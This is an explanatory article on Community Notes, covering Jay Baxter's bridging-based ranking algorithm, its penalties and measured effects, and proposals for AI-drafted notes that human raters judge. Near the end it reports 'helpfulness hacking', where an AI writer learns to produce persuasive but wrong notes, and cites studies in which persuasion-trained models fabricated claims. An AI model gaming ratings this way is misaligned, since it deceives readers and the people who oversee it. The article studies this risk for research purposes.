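# Jay Baxter on bridging-based ranking and AI-written Community Notes

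## Jay Baxter and how Community Notes works

Community Notes lets ordinary users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, add short corrections or background to other people's posts. Some users propose notes and others rate them, and X shows a note to the public only when people who usually disagree in their ratings agree that it is helpful. Twitter called the system Birdwatch until late 2022. Jay Baxter, a machine-learning engineer, led the early work on the algorithm that uses the ratings to determine which notes to show. Since 2024 he has also co-written papers on letting AI systems draft notes for human raters to judge.

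Baxter studied computer science at MIT. The *Former Members* page of MIT CSAIL's probabilistic computing group lists him as a master's student who went to Twitter as a data scientist in 2014. The earliest paper in the online bibliography *Jay Baxter*, from 2015, describes BayesDB, a system for querying both what a dataset contains and what it makes probable. Two later papers, from 2018 and 2021, come from his years working on recommender systems in Cortex, Twitter's machine-learning research group. That background carried over to Community Notes. Its algorithm is based on matrix factorization, a standard technique for predicting which films or products a person will like, which the team adapted for a different purpose.

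Baxter was the corresponding author of *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the first full account of the Community Notes algorithm. He also worked on *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a system where both people and language models write notes and only people decide which ones appear. His 2026 papers list his affiliation first as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and later as SpaceXAI, as in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). All these papers have several authors, so his own opinions are easier to find in his interviews and talks.

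### From a pilot of 500 people to an industry habit

The fullest history of the project is *The Making of Community Notes*, a group interview with Baxter, Keith Coleman and colleagues who built it, published by Asterisk magazine in November 2024. Coleman, the product manager who started the project, dates the idea to the end of 2019. Social networks then relied on internal moderation teams or on partnerships with professional fact-checkers. Both often took days to review a claim and could cover only a few, and many users did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Coleman thought crowdsourcing might solve the problems of speed and scale, as it had for Wikipedia, but the problem of trust was harder.

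Twitter opened the US pilot on 25 January 2021. It let in 500 people on the first day and kept the group at somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 for a long time, whereas most Twitter experiments began with 1% of all users. Notes appeared on a separate site, and the team was so unsure what people would write that it considered putting an animation of a burning dumpster at the top of the page. The pilot did not yet have a bridging algorithm, and a note passed if 84% of its ratings were favourable.

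Baxter and his colleagues needed the pilot's data to find a better algorithm. After 45 weeks, the pilot had produced 15,368 notes by 2,558 authors and about 160,000 ratings by 7,544 raters, according to Wojcik and colleagues. The new algorithm then ran for some months while about a fifth of the US population could see the results. According to the Asterisk interview, Community Notes launched across the US in October 2022 and worldwide in December.

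Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar approaches, according to Miller and colleagues. Meta's *Community Notes*, a policy page updated in September 2026, describes a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in past ratings. Meta has fully launched its notes only in the United States, where it has ended its third-party fact-checking programme, and has begun testing them in 16 Latin American countries. It has kept professional fact-checkers elsewhere for now.

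### The life of a note

Baxter spoke with Coleman and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, at the TED conference in April 2026. Baxter showed a post reporting damage and casualties on the USS Lincoln during the conflict with Iran. The image was AI-generated, and the note below it explained in detail what was wrong with it. Baxter thinks this level of detail is a large part of why people on both political sides trust notes more than a generic warning label (TED, 2026).

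Community Notes are written and rated by Contributors, users whom X has admitted to the programme. Anyone who meets some basic conditions can apply. In 2022 these were a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier, six months on Twitter and no recent rule violations. All Contributors can rate notes, but under rules Twitter announced in 2022, newcomers must raise their "Rating Impact" from zero to five before they can write them. According to Social Media Today, this score reflects how often a person's ratings helped to identify notes that the wider group later found helpful or unhelpful. Contributors who keep writing notes that others reject can lose the ability to write. Requiring people to rate first gives them practice in recognising good notes, but it also favours those whose judgment already matches the eventual outcome.

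Contributors work anonymously. The team originally planned to identify them, assuming that readers would want to know who wrote a note and perhaps what the author's credentials were. Early participants objected to having their names attached to a correction of the president. Coleman came to think anonymity also improved the notes, since anonymous contributors have to persuade readers through their sources.

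Once a Contributor has proposed a note, others rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can give reasons. At first the note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only Contributors can see it (Mohammadi, 2026). The algorithm can then change the status to "Currently Rated Not Helpful", which means that raters have agreed that the note is not helpful, or to "Currently Rated Helpful" (Helpful status for short). A note with Helpful status appears under the post for everyone on X, below the line "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". The pilot required at least five ratings before a note could leave "Needs More Ratings". Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for Helpful status at about ten.

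X displays only a small share of proposed notes: about 8% according to the show notes of a podcast with Baxter and Coleman, Lenny's Newsletter's *An inside look at X’s Community Notes*, and 10.9% according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Baxter defends this in the Asterisk interview, saying that not every proposed note is accurate or well written, and that users like the product because the bar is high. This is surely part of the explanation, but Miller and colleagues also found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, which means too few people had looked at them to judge their quality.

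Speed matters too, because a correction does little good after a post has finished spreading. Coleman recalls that notes took a median of about five hours in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, while some professional fact-checks of the same claims took two to four days. In 2026 Baxter said that a note on a new post sometimes appears in about 20 minutes. A note can appear at once if an earlier one covers the same image, video or link. X also notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared.

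People become more likely to delete their posts once those posts have notes, and Baxter told the TED audience that he was torn about this. He would rather people saw both the post and the note than neither, since they will probably meet the same false claim elsewhere. He added that not everyone agrees with him.

A note's Helpful status is provisional at first, because contributors can keep rating the note after it appears. Baxter considers this a strength, since a wrong note that becomes public attracts attention, people rate it down, and it disappears. The same thing can happen to a correct note. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and earned Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the original post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within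 about a day it had dropped back to "Needs More Ratings". Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies journalism, found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. The episode suggests that extra attention does not always improve the result, although the timing does not prove that the appeal caused the drop.

### Ranking by agreement across a divide

The rule that decides which notes appear is a form of bridging-based ranking, which promotes content approved by people who usually disagree. Most ranking systems instead promote whatever gets the most approval or attention overall. The general idea and its name come from Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher then at Harvard. Ovadya (2022) proposed it in the May report *Bridging-Based Ranking* as a remedy for division on social media and cited Birdwatch as an early working example. The Birdwatch team had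 been building its algorithm at the same time and adopted his term for it.

Ovadya was criticizing engagement-based ranking, in which a platform predicts what will make each user click, reply or keep watching, and shows that first. Threats and quarrels draw attention, so this kind of ranking gives more attention to the people who produce them. That attention brings them money and status, so they learn to produce more. Bridging is meant to change that incentive. An author who wants a note to appear has to write something the other side will accept, which discourages insults and weak sources before any rater sees the draft.

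Under majority voting, one large camp can get a note approved by itself. Suppose 100 people rate a note, 90 from one political camp and 10 from the other, and each camp votes as a block. If the larger camp likes the note, it gets 90% approval and clears the pilot's 84% threshold without any votes from the other camp. A group can deliberately produce the same result by organising its members to vote. Bridging gives those 90 votes much less weight than a simple count would, because they come from people who nearly always agree with one another.

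The system uses earlier ratings to infer who usually disagrees with whom, by a formula explained in the next section. It does not ask anyone for a party affiliation. Baxter told Asterisk that the team had built and compared several kinds of algorithm, and had spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. The bridging algorithm did best in the team's tests. It was also harder to manipulate, which is important because anyone can read the code and look for ways to cheat.

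Baxter also makes the stronger claim that the method almost works better when a topic is polarizing. He argued at TED that on any divisive subject, some raters are predisposed to reject a given note and will check every source before they concede that it is helpful. A note that these raters accept tends to be accurate and neutral in tone. When everyone already agrees on a subject, a sloppier note can get through.

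The argument is mainly about notes that pass, not the good ones that fail. In 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a ballot drop. About fifty notes tried to correct it. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, none of them appeared because raters could not agree even on facts that anyone could verify. Baxter had addressed such cases two years earlier, saying that if people who usually disagree cannot agree on a note, there is a limit to how useful it would be. Coleman similarly argues that a correct note that half the audience finds unfair informs few people and somewhat reduces trust in the system. This position is reasonable for a product that aims to persuade, but it is harder to defend in an election, because the people who would have accepted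 the correction do not see it either.

### No override button

Baxter gave a short talk at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum blockchain developers, and explained the principle behind Community Notes in terms they would know. The talk's abstract, *Community Notes* (Baxter, 2024), describes a "transparent and verifiable mechanism that aims to be credibly neutral". A mechanism is credibly neutral when outsiders can check that it favours nobody, without having to trust the people who run it.

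X has no button for promoting or removing an individual note. Tang asked at TED what would happen if a head of state phoned Musk and demanded the removal of a note on their post. Coleman replied that such requests do come in, but the company has no way to change a note's status. Posts by heads of state, Musk and X itself are open to notes. When the team first explained the plan to Twitter's trust and safety staff, the staff asked what would happen if a bad note got through. Coleman reasoned that nobody would trust the notes if they were the company's opinion.

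The team has stated some limits to this promise. X can remove a note that breaks X's rules for all content. Lucas Neumann, the product's designer, told Asterisk that the company could also take the whole system down, but had never changed the status of a single note. Coleman prefers not to intervene on individual notes because he sees a bad note as a fault in the system, which the team should repair.

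However, the ability to repair the system gives X considerable power, because it can change the rule that governs all notes even though it cannot alter an individual one. At TED, Baxter listed several defences against manipulation. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, may count raters with very similar histories as one person, compares volunteers' ratings with those of randomly chosen raters, and keeps a reputation score for each rater. These measures are sensible, and each affects whose opinion counts.

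To guard against abuse of that power, X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so anyone can run the code on the data and compare the result with what appears on the site. Baxter called this a "huge — but valuable — constraint" in the Asterisk interview. The team wanted to use only public data, so it worked out who disagrees with whom from the ratings instead of the more obvious source, people's likes and posts. Baxter thinks ratings are better evidence because they help decide whether a note appears, which gives people a reason to rate honestly.

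Outsiders use this access. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) ran the official code on the complete history of notes and ratings, though only its first phase, which kept the running time under 24 hours. X has also accepted changes to the code from the public, and Baxter said he would love the algorithm to be written by the people one day. For now, the company decides which changes to accept, and outsiders can publish evidence that a change is bad but cannot block it.

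X's *Introduction*, an official guide, told users early on that the company "doesn’t write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules. That no longer holds, because Baxter's team has run the largest AI writer since AI writers joined in September 2025. The writer's drafts go through the same public interface that outside developers use, and Contributors' ratings still determine which ones appear.

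## How the algorithm measures agreement across viewpoints

A rating on Community Notes depends on the rater as well as the note. Some people rate nearly every note helpful, and most rate notes more favorably when they suit their politics. The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues published in 2022 tries to remove these influences and score each note on what remains.

The algorithm works from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Nearly all of the table is empty, because the median rater in the pilot had rated eight notes out of more than 15,000. Matrix factorization describes each rater and each note with a few numbers, chosen to reproduce the existing ratings as closely as possible. The Birdwatch team used these numbers to estimate how much of each rating was a matter of taste, so that the algorithm could discount that part.

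### The formula

The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", and later versions count "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The formula is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of this rater. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's. Each factor is a single number that can be positive or negative, and their product raises the predicted rating if the signs match and lowers it if they differ. A note with a factor near zero appeals about equally to both sides. Only the product affects the prediction, so which side comes out positive is arbitrary.

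The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. A note is rated "Helpful" if this score is at least 0.40 and "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between stay at "Needs More Ratings".

To illustrate the effect with numbers set by hand, suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has average leniency (i_u = 0), and the two camps are at +0.7 and −0.7.

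| Note | Helpfulness score (i_n) | Viewpoint factor (f_n) | Predicted rating, camp at +0.7 | Predicted rating, camp at −0.7 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Helpful |
| B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.81 | −0.31 | Needs More Ratings |

The −0.31 lies outside the rating scale because the model adds its terms. It amounts to a firm "not helpful". If nine of note B's ten raters come from the camp that likes it, and only those nine approve, B has 90% approval and would have passed the pilot's earlier 84% rule. Its average predicted rating, about 0.70, is a little higher than A's. B still fails under the new rule because the viewpoint term accounts for nearly all of its support.

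### Why one-sided support earns a low score

In the real system, the algorithm finds all these numbers itself by making the following total as small as possible across all the ratings:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The other two penalize large values, a standard way to keep a few ratings from having too much influence on the model. The penalty on the intercepts μ, i_u and i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors. Explaining any pattern in the ratings by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty, so the model uses viewpoint first.

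Suppose only the camp at +0.7 has rated a note, and every one of its members called it helpful. The model starts at 0.2 and has to reach ratings of 1, a gap of 0.8. It can raise the helpfulness score, the viewpoint factor or both. With penalties of 0.15 on the score and 0.03 on the factor, the mix with the lowest total penalty puts only about 29% of the gap into the helpfulness score. That score ends up at roughly 0.23 at most, well short of the 0.40 needed to pass. With equal penalties, it would take about 67% of the gap and reach 0.54, so the note would pass on the support of one camp. If the camp at −0.7 also rates the note helpful, a higher viewpoint factor would lower that camp's predicted ratings, so the helpfulness score has to rise instead, despite its larger penalty.

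Wojcik and colleagues chose heavy penalties because they cared more about keeping bad notes off Twitter than about catching every good one. When they plotted the notes by score and viewpoint factor, the highest scores clustered near a factor of zero and the plot looked like a diamond. Baxter said in the Asterisk interview that the algorithm partly imposes this shape, and that different penalties might have produced a star or a curved diamond (Baxter and colleagues). The amount of cross-camp support a note needs therefore depends on the penalties the designers chose as well as on the raters.

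### The second pass

The algorithm first fits a model that gives each note a provisional label, then checks how well each rater's early ratings matched those labels. It drops raters who matched less than 66% of the time and fits the model again without them.

In the 2022 version, a rating counted towards this check only if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note's creation. No note could have a label before its fifth rating, and Twitter published the ratings data with a 48-hour delay, so raters could not improve their record by copying a known result. Raters who also wrote notes needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one. Together these filters, which tested quality by agreement with the algorithm's own first result, removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

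The core of the model is still in place, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the same penalties and single viewpoint factor. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that running the public code reproduced 99.7% of the real note statuses. X has added a good deal around that core. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the deployed system also has separate models for topics and groups of raters, and that it blocks notes whose viewpoint factor is 0.5 or higher, or -0.5 or lower.

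### What the notes did to readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users outside the Birdwatch programme. They randomly assigned some people to see a misleading post alone and others to see it with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group judged whether the note was helpful.

In the survey's second wave, in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old supermajority rule. This is the paper's only direct comparison of the two rules, and it probably overstates the advantage of matrix factorization. The team used the same wave to choose among its candidate algorithms, and the top result in such a selection is often partly due to chance. The matrix factorization result also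 came from only 1,081 responses, against 4,027 for the supermajority rule.

The third wave, in April 2022, is a better guide to the size of the effect because the team had already settled on the algorithm. The team surveyed 15,935 people, and those who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the post. The smaller figure may partly reflect the choice of notes, since the team included any with a score of 0.3 or more, even some that would not have qualified for Helpful status. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, though 78% of Democrats found the notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 48% of Republicans. The algorithm had still narrowed this gap in the second wave, when its picks scored about ten percentage points higher than the baselines among Republicans and three points higher among Democrats.

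However, the notes had no significant effect when the survey asked whether the post was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. That is plausible, but it means the main finding depends on which question one thinks is right to ask.

Twitter also ran live tests between July and September 2022, before the full US launch. People randomly assigned to see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts underneath. These figures measure how individuals responded to a post they saw, not how far the post spread overall.

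In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,753 received a visible note. They compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts that had proposed notes but no visible one, chosen so that its activity had grown in the same way until the note appeared. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, it cut reposts by 45.7%, likes by 43.5% and views by 14.0%. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were smaller, at 11.4%, 13.0% and 5.7%, because so much of the activity had come before the note.

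The comparison posts are imperfect stand-ins, since raters had declined to approve notes on them. However, when Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during the extra hour, as a sound method should show. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the evidence as a whole. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, they describe the consensus on such effects as weak, especially for the early stage of a post's spread and for posts by influential users.

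### From agreement to accuracy

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a persuasive note can still be wrong. The case for accuracy rests on Baxter's argument that sceptical raters check a note before they accept it. This should work well when at least one side has a motive to look for mistakes, but less well for errors that both sides believe or that nobody cares enough to check.

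The 2022 surveys cannot settle the matter, because the team screened the notes first. It began the third wave with 103 notes that had scored at least 0.3 and removed three because they contained errors of fact on matters of broad public interest. This was right for the survey participants, but it means the results describe notes that had already passed a human check. The three removals are also a little evidence that high-scoring notes were mostly, but not always, sound.

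*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after Twitter dropped the 84% rule in February 2022. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average for helpfulness, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few notes only a large improvement would have been significant. The evaluators judged helpfulness, which is close to accuracy but not the same. Truong and colleagues, who are critical of the system, cite early research that found community fact-checkers nearly as accurate as professionals. Jay Baxter says that notes are "incorrect sometimes". Overall, Helpful status is reasonable evidence that a note is accurate, but well short of a guarantee.

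### Contentious topics

Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that bridging might fail to show good notes on contentious political topics, because it needs at least a few people on each side who can agree. In an extreme case, it might work only on trivial topics. They said Birdwatch was producing high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics, and that they would keep watching for this problem.

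Baxter gave a similar answer two years later, telling Asterisk that a reasonable number of notes still appear on the most polarising subjects, often on objective points, such as the fact that a video of a bombing is two years old. Coleman went further and said that most of the notes people see are about polarising political topics.

Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes by topic. In their figures for 2026, X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration, compared with 10.85% of all notes. X does still publish many notes on divisive subjects, including over 9,000 of the more than 127,000 that contributors wrote about elections. But a note about a scam is about four times as likely to appear as one about immigration. Some of that gap may be deserved, since heated subjects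 probably attract more bad notes as well as more stubborn raters, but the publication rates don't show how much of the gap is due to each.

Andreou and Sirivianos also question whether one viewpoint factor is enough. In 2022 a second factor barely improved the model's predictions, so the team left it out to avoid overfitting and said it expected to add more factors as the number of Contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found that a second factor now helps considerably, while a third adds almost nothing. They read the first factor as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. The second label is their interpretation, but one test suggests the pattern behind it is real. They left out all notes about COVID and Ukraine, learned two factors for each rater from notes on other subjects, and found that the second factor helped predict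 how the same people rated the excluded notes.

A single factor cannot represent both kinds of disagreement separately. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second factor to the model would not get the notes in the latter group published, because their helpfulness scores stay low either way. X would also have to choose between requiring agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting it across either one, which would be looser.

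### Do raters learn to guess the result?

Bridging depends on raters giving their own opinions. But since September 2022, newcomers have had to earn a score called Rating Impact before they can write notes, and they earn it when their ratings match a note's eventual result. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing the Auditors* that this teaches people in the minority to go along with the majority.

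Researchers rebuilt the viewpoint factors for each week and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Among minority raters, the share of ratings given to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

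Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each rating is a weighted average of the rater's honest opinion and the result they expect, with less weight on the honest opinion when a note is controversial. They prove that if raters behave this way, the helpfulness score settles on the wrong value for at least some notes, however many ratings come in. They propose giving more weight to raters who behave consistently, whether or not they agree with the outcome. On past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the average error by only 6%.

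The proof shows how conformity would affect the scores, but it is less certain that raters are conforming. The study is observational, and Twitter opened Community Notes to the whole US in the same October and relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Bertani and colleagues also found viewpoints becoming less polarised between March and September 2022, mostly before Rating Impact existed. They suggest, more charitably, that bridging encouraged people to judge notes across party lines. The pattern held when they looked only at people who had been active before the change. Raters would drift towards the centre whether they had become fairer or had learned to guess the result, so the factors alone cannot show which happened.

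Baxter's team is not known to have replied publicly to Alimohammadi and colleagues. The rule that only early ratings count stops people from copying a published result, but they can still guess what the result will be.

### Errors in a simulated crowd

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so it is hard to measure how often the algorithm gets one wrong. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a bias, and each rater a leniency and a bias. They then generated ratings from these values and ran X's public code to see which notes it would publish.

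In an easy simulation, where 2,000 unpolarised raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm did very well. It held back 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. It did much worse in larger simulations, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and ratings as sparse as on X. In these, it held back more than 40% of helpful notes under every condition tested, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

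The last figure is alarming, but it comes from one end of the range that Truong and colleagues explored, and all the results depend on the populations they invented. They also focused on the core model, while the deployed system has extra checks. The finding about missed notes is more convincing because it appeared under every condition, and it fits the stated preference of Baxter's team for missing good notes over showing bad ones. The contrast with the easy case suggests that a shortage of ratings causes much of the problem. Baxter's team has no known public reply to this study either.

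*Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 paper that Baxter co-wrote, found that coordinated users could deliberately push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. X has since deployed mitigations.

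## The case for AI drafts judged by human raters

About nine in ten posts with a proposed Community Note never had one shown. *Supernotes* (2024), by De, Bakker and colleagues, puts the share at 91%, but also reports that 12.5% of such posts had a note reach Helpful status. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from exactly the same count. Contributors had written more than 1.28 million notes by October 2024, so much of their work was going unseen.

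Baxter was one of the paper's four authors. The team suspected that many notes failed because they were one-sided or because each contained only part of the useful context. In one example, a post said President Biden would cancel millions of people's medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note said a president lacks the authority to do this, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another said the administration was planning to remove medical debt from credit reports. A third began "He's not going to do it", which was unlikely to persuade Biden's supporters. All three still needed more ratings. The AI-written Supernote combined the points about authority and credit reports in neutral language and cited both sources.

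### How the system writes a Supernote

The system first gives the post, some of its proposed notes, and the tags raters gave those notes to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The system uses only notes that call the post misleading and still need more ratings. The model writes 100 candidate notes for each post, using different selections of the proposed notes in different orders so that the candidates vary.

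A second model then predicts how a particular rater would rate each candidate note. De and colleagues trained it on 2.1 million public ratings. It takes numerical representations of the post and the note, plus the leniency and viewpoint factor that the Community Notes algorithm has estimated for the rater, and outputs a probability for each of the three possible ratings. On later ratings not used in training, it scored 0.85 on AUC, a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

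These predictions make up a simulated jury. The system picks real raters at random, predicts their ratings of a candidate note and feeds those ratings into the Community Notes formula to get a helpfulness score. It draws each rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. If it always took the most likely rating, a jury of people who were each 60% likely to say "helpful" would be unanimous. Drawing at random cut the average error in the predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09. That error is still large, given that a note needs 0.40 to pass, so the jury is better at ranking notes than at predicting whether one will appear. When the team tested it on old posts with several notes, the note it scored highest was the real top scorer 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate of guessing. With more than three notes, this fell to 49%.

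The system also rejects any candidate that is argumentative or speculative, exceeds 280 characters (not counting links), or contains a link that is broken or absent from the original notes. About 8% of candidates failed because of invalid links, which the model had usually cut short and occasionally invented. The ban on new links is a sensible safeguard because it limits the AI to sources that a person has already supplied. However, none of the checks confirms that the linked page supports the note's claims, and the team left that for future work.

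### Tests with recruited readers

De and colleagues tested Supernotes on 100 posts with 42 paid participants in the US, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. For each post, participants saw the Supernote and the best existing note in random order, without knowing which was which, and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a second experiment, 20 people compared Supernotes with summaries picked at random from the same model's candidates, and chose the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The simulated jury therefore helps, though much of the advantage over existing notes probably comes from merging them.

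The 75.2% figure applies to a favourable set of posts. The team included a post only if the simulated jury had already predicted that its Supernote would beat the best existing note and score above 0.40. This matches how the system would work in practice, because it would publish only its promising drafts, but the figure is weak evidence about the posts left out. When the team ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes formula, Supernotes averaged 0.32, below the threshold for Helpful status, and existing notes averaged 0.24. Each note had only about five ratings, which pulls scores towards zero, so the same notes might have passed with more ratings on X.

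The participants also had to rate whatever the survey showed them, whereas Contributors choose what to rate. Most importantly, the experiment measured how helpful people found the notes. Participants thought the Supernotes had better sources and more context, but De and colleagues did not measure whether the notes were accurate.

### The argument for human judges

Supernotes need human-written notes to merge. In the 2025 proposal by Li and colleagues, AI would also research and write notes from scratch, leaving only the rating to people. The paper reports no experiments, and its argument depends on four claims: that trust in Community Notes comes from who rates the notes rather than who drafts them; that a diverse group of raters can tell good AI drafts from bad ones; that raters can keep up with the volume; and that their feedback can improve the AI without making every note sound alike.

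The claim about trust explains why they would not also let AI make the final decision. They fear that an AI judge would meet the same distrust as professional fact-checkers. The claim also fits the anonymity of existing notes. But some Contributors do care who drafts the notes. De and colleagues' 2026 study of notes that X's AI drafts and people help revise found that 4.8% of written suggestions objected to the use of AI. That is a small minority, but these Contributors chose to take part, and the general public may feel differently.

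### Persuasive but inaccurate notes

Li and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own proposal. An AI that aims for high helpfulness ratings may learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

Research on persuasion suggests the worry is justified. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 76,977 people, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the models that made the most such claims tended to be less accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training models only on how far they shifted beliefs led to substantially more misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. A reward that also depended on how the model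 persuaded, combined with strategy guidance and a better starting model, reduced the problem without making the models less persuasive. Community Notes should be a harder test for false claims than either study, because a note has to convince people who usually disagree with each other.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy. They used GPT-4.1 to check 634 health notes with Helpful status against the notes' own sources. About 11% cited nothing relevant, and another 14% misrepresented relevant sources. One note responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of widespread heart damage from COVID-19 vaccines, but the page the note cited never mentioned vaccines. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that misrepresented their sources and found unsupported claims, misread evidence and overgeneralisation.

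This conclusion goes beyond what they measured. They didn't show raters the same claim in fluent and clumsy versions, and raters may have approved the notes for other reasons, such as already knowing that the post was false. A note can also be true even if its source is poor. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), whom Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate. Still, the health study suggests that raters approve a fair number of badly sourced notes. The notes date from before X admitted AI writers, so people wrote them without any training to maximise their ratings. An AI with that training could make more of these sourcing mistakes.

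AI did well as a writer in the same study. OpenAI's o3 model found its own sources and wrote notes for the posts with those 634 notes. Its notes passed every check 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the human notes. AI models judged these notes too, and they may favour AI prose. Wu and colleagues would like AI to check the facts while people provide oversight and a range of viewpoints. That could catch bad sourcing, but it would give a model part of the decision that Li and colleagues want to leave entirely to people.

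### Debate as help for raters

Li and colleagues prefer to use AI to help raters judge for themselves. One AI would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide which made the better case. AI safety researchers call this kind of method scalable oversight, meaning ways to help people supervise AI systems they could not reliably supervise alone.

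Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a task close to rating notes. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims before and after hearing from AI. When two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The danger of a lone persuasive AI was clearest when it argued against people who had started with the right answer, who kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

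*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, which supports leaving the decision to people.

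These results make debate a promising remedy, but each task in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, and few volunteers are likely to spend that long on a note. Debate would probably make the most sense for a small number of disputed notes that many people are about to see.

### Volume, human writers and style

AI can write far more notes than people can rate. Li and colleagues suggest concentrating on widely seen posts, grouping near-identical drafts so that raters see only a few, and reusing approved notes when a claim reappears. Reuse would save the most effort, since one set of ratings could cover many posts, but a note that suits a serious claim may look foolish under a joke that repeats it.

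Human writers may also lose interest if an AI usually writes a note first. Li and colleagues think this would be a loss, because people are better at breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how others will read them. People also found uses for notes that the designers had not planned, such as flagging scams and crediting the original creators of copied posts. The proposed remedy is AI "co-pilots" that find sources and polish drafts for human writers. These would make writing easier, but they wouldn't necessarily make people feel needed, and Li and colleagues accept that co-pilots could make human notes blander too. Contributors build a reputation when their notes appear, so the Supernotes team wanted a fair way to share credit among the people whose notes an AI had merged.

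### Training on community ratings

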